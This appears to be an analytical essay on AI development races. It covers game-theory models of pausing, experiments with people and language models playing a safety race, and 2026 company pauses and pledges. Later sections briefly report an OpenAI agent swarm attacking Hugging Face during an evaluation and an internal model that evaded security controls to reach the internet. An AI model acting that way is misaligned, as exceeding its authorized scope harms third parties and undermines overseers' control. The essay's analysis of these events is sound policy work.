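Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma comparison argue that a developer would gain nothing by going fast alone if disaster were likely enough. Suppose two developers can each go fast by building a superintelligence or be careful by holding off. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds first and keeps control, it gets W and its rival gets −W. Whoever builds first loses control with probability p, and then both get D, a large negative number.

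If B holds off, A gets 0 by holding off too and (1 − p)W + pD by building. Building is therefore worse for A when

p > W / (W + |D|)

where |D| is the size of the loss in a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It would be 50% if disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad.

If B builds, A gets −(1 − p)W + pD by holding off. If A builds too, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize and the loss cancel out on average and A gets pD. Building is therefore better for A by (1 − p)W, however bad a disaster would be. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The table below shows A's payoffs when W is 100 and D is −900.

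| Chance of disaster | Both hold off | A holds off alone | A builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −140 | 50 | −45 |
| 15% | 0 | −220 | −50 | −135 |

Above the threshold, a joint pause is stable once both developers are in it, but they may never get there. A should hold off only if the probability it assigns to B holding off is greater than (1 − p)W / (p|D|). At the same 9-to-1 ratio, A needs this much confidence in B:

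| Chance of disaster | 10% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed | 100% | 81% | 63% | 44% | 26% |

A developer that thinks the risk of disaster is just above the threshold would hold off only if it were nearly certain that its rival would too. If it saw an even chance of that, it would hold off only if it thought the risk was above about 18%.

Two of the model's assumptions affect how much confidence A needs, but not the threshold. When B holds off, A has no race to lose, so A would make the same choice even if losing were much worse than winning is good, or if one developer were the favorite.

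A more important assumption is that the risk is the same whether a developer races or builds alone. A developer without a rival could take its time. Suppose this cut the risk from 15% to 8%. Building alone would then be worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = 20, which is better than holding off. The developer would slow down if its rival did, but it would not stop. We should therefore compare the threshold with the risk of building without competition, which may be much lower than the risk of a race.

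The model also assigns a joint pause a value of 0, meaning it is neither good nor bad. Both sides would have more reason to accept a pause if it led to a safe superintelligence they could share. But an elderly leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure aging might see any delay as a serious loss. If the pause were worth −20 to this leader, the threshold would rise from 10% to 12%.

### When developers disagree about the danger

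Now suppose the developers disagree about the risk. A puts it at 5% and B at 15%, though both still think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A builds whatever B does, because building gives A 50 rather than 0 if B holds off, and −45 rather than −140 if B builds. B would hold off if A did, but B knows A's views and expects it to build. B therefore builds too, because that gives it −135 rather than −220.

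No amount of trust between them would prevent this. If B promised to hold off and A believed it, A would still build, because it would get 50 instead of 0. But A would rather both paused, which is worth 0 to it, than both raced, which is worth −45. So A would have reason to sign a treaty that bound them both, and to break one that relied on good faith. Evidence that raised A's estimate above 10% would help, but only if A also came to trust B. At an estimate of 12%, A would need to be 81% sure that B would hold off.

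Suspecting a disagreement can have the same effect. Suppose both developers put the risk at 15%, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other puts it at 5%. Then neither can be more than 60% sure that the other will hold off. Each needs to be 63% sure before it will hold off itself, so both build a machine, though neither developer would have done so if it had known the other's views.

The problem grows with the number of developers, because a single optimist is enough to cause it. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of being an optimist who will build regardless, and that everyone who builds is equally likely to win. A developer that puts the risk at 15% should hold off if it has four rivals, but build if it has five.

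Developers have to guess at each other's views. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is not zero. Developers would still have to guess if each published an estimate, because one that meant to build could give a high number to persuade its rivals to wait. Even an honest estimate would not show how bad the developer thinks a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

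### Could two states agree to pause?

Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model to ask the same question about states. They fix the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary the harm a catastrophe would do, C, measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. A state that races gains a speed advantage equal to a lead of 0.15. The leading state does not always win, because the model includes uncertainty about the technology, σ.

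Suppose the winner takes everything. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let k be 0.15/σ. Then a state will

- pause if its rival pauses when C > (1 − e⁻ᵏ)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1
- pause even if its rival races when C > 0.85(eᵏ − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

For two equal states and a σ of 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Between those values, each state does what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. The next table applies the formulas to states with different leads.

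| Stable outcome | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 2.8 | C below 1.4 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never |
| Leader pauses, trailing state races | never | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 3.6 |

Trust matters only when the states are close. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to take a risk, while the trailing state has a great deal to gain from a sprint. Assurance would not help in the range where the leader pauses alone, because the trailing state does better by racing whether or not the leader pauses.

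Uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race.

This model gives more reason to hope for pauses than the one for developers. When a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, two equal states each pause whatever the other does. In the developers' model, with the same ratio and the same 15% risk, each developer had to be 63% sure that the other would pause. The results differ mainly because the models treat pausing differently. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its equal races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe, so its pause cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. But it is hard to see how a state that had halted its development of superintelligence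 could still be the first to develop it. If it couldn't, pausing while the other state raced would not reduce the risk.

Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, but their formulas imply that if one of two otherwise equal states put the cost at 1 and the other at 5, the first would race whatever the second did, and the second would race in response. If the second put the cost at 10, it would pause and let the first race alone.

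In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as a stag hunt. They think each state has an extreme preference for joint restraint, but say their analysis would hold even if that preference were mild.

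A mild preference for a joint pause is enough to make the pause stable, but makes it harder to reach. In the developers' model, the preference is mild when the risk is just above the threshold, which is when each developer has to be most certain that the others will pause. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman propose verification as the remedy. They expect it to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Verification would be much less likely to work if civilian companies could build superintelligence by extending their ordinary products.

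The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite, that states will race even when catastrophe is likely because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This is a good reason to race while a rival is racing, but a state no longer faces defeat if its rival has stopped. Fear of defeat still makes a pause more fragile. If losing were as bad as a disaster in the developers' model, the confidence needed to pause at a 15% risk would rise from 63% to 89%.

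A government's interests may also differ from those of its citizens. A joint pause could be best for the citizens of both countries, while a president facing an election gains by announcing a breakthrough. Roussel and colleagues list this among the complications their model leaves out.

### How talk of a race can start one

If developers or states are in a stag hunt, what they say about one another can change what they do. Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, has long argued that AI may not be an arms race. One side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but she wrote in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Time, 2023) that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be a losing move.

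Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are racing but denies that this proves they have good reason to. She compares them to rival cities racing to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace warns that calling this a race gives people an excuse to move fast despite great harm to others. It also leads them to give up on coordination, because they assume that their rivals are committed to winning and cannot be dissuaded.

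Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) for the point that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) applies a similar argument to China. Leading American AI companies at first talked about benefits for all of humanity, but over about two years they increasingly described AI as a zero-sum game. Werner argues that this rhetoric wins support from the American government but also gives China a reason to join the race. Donald Trump has since declared that "America is going to win it", a line quoted in the essay *Please don't win the AI race*.

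In the developers' model, one way such talk can work is by lowering a developer's confidence that its rival will hold off. A developer that puts the risk at 15% and is 70% sure its rival will hold off does the same, but if a speech by the rival lowers that confidence to 60%, it builds. The rival sees this and builds too, so the speech seems to have been right. A credible promise to hold off could reverse the process.

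Talk can also make winning seem more valuable. Suppose a developer decides that winning is worth 200 instead of 100, while a disaster would still mean a loss of 900. Its threshold rises from 10% to 18%. At a risk of 15%, it will now build even if its rival holds off, so promises no longer help. Talk that "whoever wins AI, wins" can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, whereas talk that "our rivals will never stop" can turn it into a race that assurance could still end.

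The argument that talk of a race encourages racing is weaker if developers were already in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would race whatever anyone said. It is also hard to test, since people talk about a race more when one is already under way. Researchers could separate cause from effect with an experiment that describes the same game as a race to some players and in neutral terms to others.

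### When people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han told all participants in their experiment that they were companies in a technological race, and varied only the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%). A winner faced the full risk only if all of their moves had been unsafe. The prize was 100 units, worth £2, and a race lasted nine rounds on average.

If each player could only choose to be always safe or always unsafe, the expected payoffs would be as follows.

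| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe play is best whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. The other two rows are stag hunts. At 60%, a player should play safe if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, that threshold falls to 3%.

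People responded much less than they should have, given these numbers. From the second round on, they made unsafe moves 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The preregistered prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% failed, as did the prediction that their attitudes to risk, measured by which of six gambles they chose beforehand, would explain how they played.

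The difference between 10% and the higher levels is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it is weak evidence about the effect of danger. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after they had seen the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group at 60%. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

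Players may have chosen unsafe moves so often partly because they could change their choice each round. A player who makes one unsafe move and then plays safe will finish half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe, and so win the whole prize. Over nine rounds, this carries a risk of at most 10%, even in the most dangerous version. Always playing safe, whatever the rival does, is therefore never an equilibrium in the full game, although starting safe and then copying the rival can be.

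In the exploratory analysis, a rival's last unsafe move was the clearest predictor of an unsafe move by a player, nearly doubling the odds. This suggests that many people would slow down if a rival did. But some of the association may exist because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In another analysis that allowed for these differences, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about a third, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

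The evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move, and it disappeared after a player's own unsafe move.

Another limit is that the setback hit only the winner, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would harm the loser too. In the most dangerous version of the experiment, a player could be better off staying just behind an unsafe rival and keeping its small earnings. The results are therefore evidence of how people respond to a rival, but not of how they would respond to a disaster that would harm them both.

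### What weak selection means here

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game. Each player always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or copies its rival's last move after starting with either a safe or an unsafe one. Players copy one another's strategies by the same rule as in the model of a hundred developers, where β sets how much success matters.

At a β of 2, the model predicts that about 99% of moves will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People did not behave this way. With random strategy changes set at a rate of 5%, the model fitted their behaviour best at a β of 0.01. At that value, success has little effect on copying. A player copies someone who earns 50 more units 62% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who earns the same.

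The low β means that payoffs predicted choices poorly in this experiment, possibly because of confusion, boredom, kindness or the small sums at stake. It does not show that selection among AI companies is weak. Each person played one race of about nine rounds against one rival, and nobody gained customers, went out of business or copied a successful stranger's strategy.

The fit is also only weak evidence that people follow the model's rules. As β approaches zero, the four strategies become equally common, and about half of all moves are unsafe. The actual rates were 56% to 64%, so a model in which people choose almost at random was bound to come fairly close. The comparison does show that strong imitation of success does not explain how these participants behaved. They gave up a good deal of money at 90%, and anyone who assumes perfect calculation in real races should explain why the actors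 there would calculate better than these participants did.

### When language models play the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. The table shows the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds and how much a statistical model relied on the rival's last move to predict a player's next move. The statistical model could also use the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the level of risk and the round.

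| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models in how often it made unsafe moves.

GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human figure in the first column but not in the second, because its moves depended little on its rival's. The figure for Claude Opus 5 in the second column is misleading. Both it and its rival made unsafe moves almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so the rival's last move was mostly a sign of which version of the game they were playing. Claude Opus 5's pattern is closer to the best strategy under the game's payoffs than anything people did.

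Individual models also played in less varied ways than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with safe moves by both players. An industry that left such decisions to copies of one model could therefore be more uniform than one run by people, which could be good or bad.

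The prompt's description of a company executive's attitude to risk affected play more than anything in the race. For the models tested this way, describing the executive as highly tolerant of risk rather than highly averse to it raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. Whether a model slows down when its rival does may therefore depend mostly on the character its owner has told it to adopt.

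Adding players did not consistently raise or lower the rate of unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These trials were small, and the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In a related test, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Whether the story around the game affected play then depended on which letter stood for the safe move, although the game was the same either way. The seven models in the table may understand the game much better than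 Qwen did, but until someone checks, their choices are poor evidence of what a developer that knew the stakes would do.

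## Do careful developers change course or lose their place?

The players in these experiments had a few pounds or nothing at stake, while AI companies have billions. Since 2023, those companies have left a public record of pledges, pauses and sales. If incentives drive the race, the same companies should stay at the front and change their conduct as their rivals do. If selection drives it, careful companies should keep their habits and lose ground to faster ones.

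The average level of care can fall because careful developers become less careful or because they lose market share, and arithmetic can separate the two effects. Suppose a careful company tests each model for 20 weeks, a fast one tests for 10, and each has half the market, so the average weighted by market share is 15 weeks. Two years later the careful company tests for 12 weeks and has 40% of the market, the fast one still tests for 10, and the average is 10.8. The careful company's shorter testing accounts for 3.6 weeks of the fall, which is its cut of 8 weeks multiplied by its average market share of 45%. The other 0.6 weeks come from the customers it lost. Economists use the same kind of calculation to tell whether an industry became more productive because its firms improved or because its better firms grew.

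OpenAI changed its conduct between 2023 and 2025, cutting its test periods from six months to sometimes less than a week. If it had held half the market throughout, this cut alone would have lowered the industry's average test period, weighted by market share, by about 12.5 weeks. For selection to lower the average as much, half the market would have had to move from a company that tested for 26 weeks to one that tested for a single week. Nobody can do the calculation for the whole industry, however, without test periods for OpenAI's rivals.

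### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety rules give the clearest signs that they watch each other. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put them in place, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The incentive explanation predicts a rule like this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team can take full precautions without losing the race only if it is far enough ahead.

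The old pledge had an exception too. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

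All three companies rely on the two-country model's argument that one developer's restraint does little to reduce a danger a rival has already created. This is plausible for dangers such as weapon instructions, which people can get from the most careless developer. It is less plausible for accidents, because if a second company's agents also escape, they add to the harm done by the first company's.

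These clauses are evidence of what the companies want to be free to do. They would also be evidence of how companies act if one had used its clause after a rival lowered its safeguards.

Anthropic has also offered to slow down if others do. Fudan University describes an Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to coordinate to slow or pause the training of their most advanced models, under strict conditions. Tech Trenches dismissed the company's first offer of this kind, which applied only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". A developer in a stag hunt would make this offer and mean it, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it if it expected at least one rival to refuse. So until the rivals accept, we can infer little from the offer about which game Anthropic is in.

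### Companies that slowed down without waiting

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down before their rivals agreed to do the same. OpenAI did so after accidents, including one in July 2026 in which a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August.

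The next pause came in September, when an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, according to Business Standard. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

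In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledge that the September pause hurt OpenAI competitively and say the company decided on it without knowing what standards its rivals were following. A developer in the first section's stag hunt would pause without that knowledge only if it was already fairly confident that its rivals would cooperate.

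In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) than the company had at the time. Anthropic says no accident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

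An earlier delay probably set Anthropic back more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was therefore holding back its best model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause, though the policy change alone would have suggested the opposite.

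These episodes are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the selection explanation, in which developers never change their habits. They also don't fit an incentive explanation in which developers respond only to each other. In September, Amodei gave two reasons why he had come to favor a slower pace: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He argued that developers could now make good use of extra time.

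In terms of the payoff tables, Amodei had come to see more danger in being fast and more benefit in being careful. OpenAI's pauses fit the variant of the two-country model in which each fast developer adds its own share of danger. In that variant, a developer does better by being careful whether or not its rival is. A company whose own agents are breaking into other people's computers has reasons to pause regardless of what Google is doing.

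Some of those reasons came from governments. Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The incentive explanation can include such pressure, but the pressure makes OpenAI's restraint weaker evidence of what the company would do on its own.

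### What a few weeks cost

The smaller a company's lead, the more a delay hurts its position. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic delayed by six weeks while its rivals carried on at full speed, it would lose almost half of a three-month lead over its nearest American rival, or about a sixth of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one.

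This arithmetic probably overstates the time lost. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and makes up some of that time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But he has also said Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

The 14-day wait seems to be even less of a setback. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. A 14-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 37 days in total. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A company might accept a delay that short even in a prisoner's dilemma,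 for the sake of its reputation or its staff.

OpenAI's September pause also gave its rivals a chance to get ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma they would take it, but in a stag hunt they would slow down too if they thought the pause would last. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently decided to delay its next pretraining run.

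Neither fact settles whether restraint spreads from one company to another. Google must have trained Argon well before OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic may have been reacting to the same accidents as OpenAI rather than to the pause. Amodei had urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. Settling the question would require a company to pause for a reason that its rivals did not share.

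### Who says they would slow down together?

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In line with the incentive explanation, they wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once.

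The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. In a stag hunt, that would help, because developers that privately want to be careful may still go fast until each knows that the others want the same, and knows that they know it.

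Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within three months, OpenAI had temporarily paused much of its training. The statement commits nobody to slowing down, since its signatories ask for the option to do so later. Many of them also don't decide when their company releases a model.

On 9 September, three days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI appealed for outside help in slowing the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). After the essay, Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. He also said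 that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before it dealt with safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

Other support was less specific. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI also builds leading models, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

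Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together and saying that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each company already delays models that seem unsafe, there is no coordination failure to solve. But his chief scientist had signed a statement saying that companies feel pressure not to slow down alone.

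Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025, long before this proposal, that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. Huang's payoffs differ from those in the tables, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors and earns more when they all spend heavily.

According to Alberto, Trump also refused to support a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI industry through technological barriers. So the people most willing to slow down run American companies, but they would need governments to enforce a slowdown, and those governments were suspicious of the idea or of each other. In the developers' model, doubts about a single rival can be enough to keep everyone building.

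Amodei is willing to slow down, but he still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wrote in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The statements are therefore good evidence that several companies would accept a slowdown that kept their relative positions roughly the same, but much weaker evidence that any of them would accept one that put its lead in doubt.

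### Have careful companies lost ground?

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine, since it presents itself as the careful one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months before Claude came out, and ChatGPT became the chatbot most people knew. This first long delay may well have lost Anthropic a market. In the earlier market example, such a disadvantage would grow every year.

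Anthropic instead caught up with OpenAI in sales, despite holding back Mythos for four months of 2026. By the end of July, its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. A later Axios report, based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, so Anthropic's lead may have been brief. The two companies may also count revenue differently.

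Investors were not put off either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, which UA.News calls the largest such sale in history. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. If developers need investors' money to grow, OpenAI's accidents put it at a disadvantage.

The simplest form of the selection explanation predicts that the company with the most careful reputation will lose its place, and so far that prediction has failed. A defender could answer that one company's success proves little. In the earlier calculation with two developers, the careful one outgrew the fast one by luck in about one year out of three, even though selection favored the fast one. Anthropic may also have grown for reasons unrelated to care, such as models that programmers like.

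A better reply is that Anthropic changed its practices. It dropped its pledge to pause and released models at the same pace as its rivals, including two on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Perhaps it would have shrunk if it had done neither. When a company changes course before it loses customers, nobody can observe how many it would have lost.

Fear of losing ground can also make a company change course. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. On this view, managers expect selection to act against them, so they change course before it does. We would then see companies change their conduct without being displaced, even though the threat of displacement caused the change. A company that ignored the threat would be more informative,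 but no leading developer has refused to compete for long enough to show what happens.

### Newcomers and followers

Selection could also work through new companies that never had careful habits. New companies can clearly enter the race. Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023 and soon had a model among the leaders. Xiaomi, best known for phones, said in September 2026 that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the best model whose weights anyone could download. The model scored 46.3 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

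None of these newcomers had displaced the leaders by that autumn. Alberto wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Google's success with Gemini 4 Neon in November shows that such judgments can quickly become outdated, although Google was already an established developer.

Followers may stay behind partly because they depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Following lets them train on the outputs of American models, imitate techniques that have already worked and avoid experiments that have failed.

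If American companies hold back finished models for another six months, their followers also have to wait longer to learn from them, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay about the same. The market example assumed instead that fast developers grow at the same rate whatever the careful ones do. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it. American companies would lose some sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

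A careful leader is thus safer from followers than the simple calculation implies, but it is less safe from an equally strong rival that can make its own discoveries than it is from followers. A six-week delay at Anthropic may barely help a Chinese company that learns from Claude, but still let OpenAI or Google get ahead.

### Rinehart's race toward better alignment

The writer Will Rinehart thinks competition rewards care. Boudry quotes his argument that pressure to release new models "has also created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools". Rinehart calls this a race to the bottom that leads, surprisingly, toward better alignment, and he cites newer models' higher scores on alignment tests. Boudry sees the result as an example of domestication.

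The claim is persuasive for faults that buyers notice. A company that lets an AI agent edit its software will not keep paying for one that deletes files or ignores instructions. If Anthropic's models behave better at this kind of work, its care may have helped it grow, and selection among developers would favor that care. Incentives would also favor it, because rivals would have to match Anthropic to keep their customers.

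This argument is less persuasive for faults that buyers do not see. A customer can't tell how well a developer protects its weights from theft, or how a model behaves inside the developer's own network. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face came out of an evaluation, where no customer could have complained about it. El and Zou's experiment suggests that competition for approval can even make hidden faults more common. Higher scores on alignment tests would be stronger evidence if independent testers had chosen the tests in secret and if higher scores predicted fewer accidents.

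Amodei's "Race to the Top" goes further than Rinehart's argument because it relies on recruits and the press as well as customers. But he admits that leading helps a company pull others toward careful practices and also speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to run two races at once, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad bargain if the best practices on offer are still inadequate. Companies could become more careful on average, by any measure they use, while the danger grew faster.

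### Care that outsiders cannot measure

Nearly all the evidence here about how careful developers are comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's share prospectus gives some reason beyond the company's word to believe that it delayed its work. In it, the company told investors in October that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches is skeptical of the company's motives but accepts for this reason that something changed. Outsiders still cannot learn from the prospectus how much safer the extra weeks made the next model.

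The companies also gain from looking careful. Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry leader helps to write rules that burden its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025, according to UA.News. The company's fears could be sincere even if the charge is true of its lobbying. But because a company can gain from calling for everyone to slow down, the call is poor evidence of how that company would behave.

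Embedded evaluators could eventually provide a better measure. Zvi credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts developers' reports on their own risks, since a company that wanted to game them probably could.

Repeating the calculation at the start of this section for the whole industry would require yearly figures for each company's revenue and how careful it was. A first measure of care could combine weeks of testing, the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety, and a count of accidents checked by someone outside the company. Even so, five leading companies from 2023 through 2025 would give only 15 pairs of figures, and one popular model could change a company's revenue more than anything its safety team did.

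## What agreements and enforcement would have to do under each explanation

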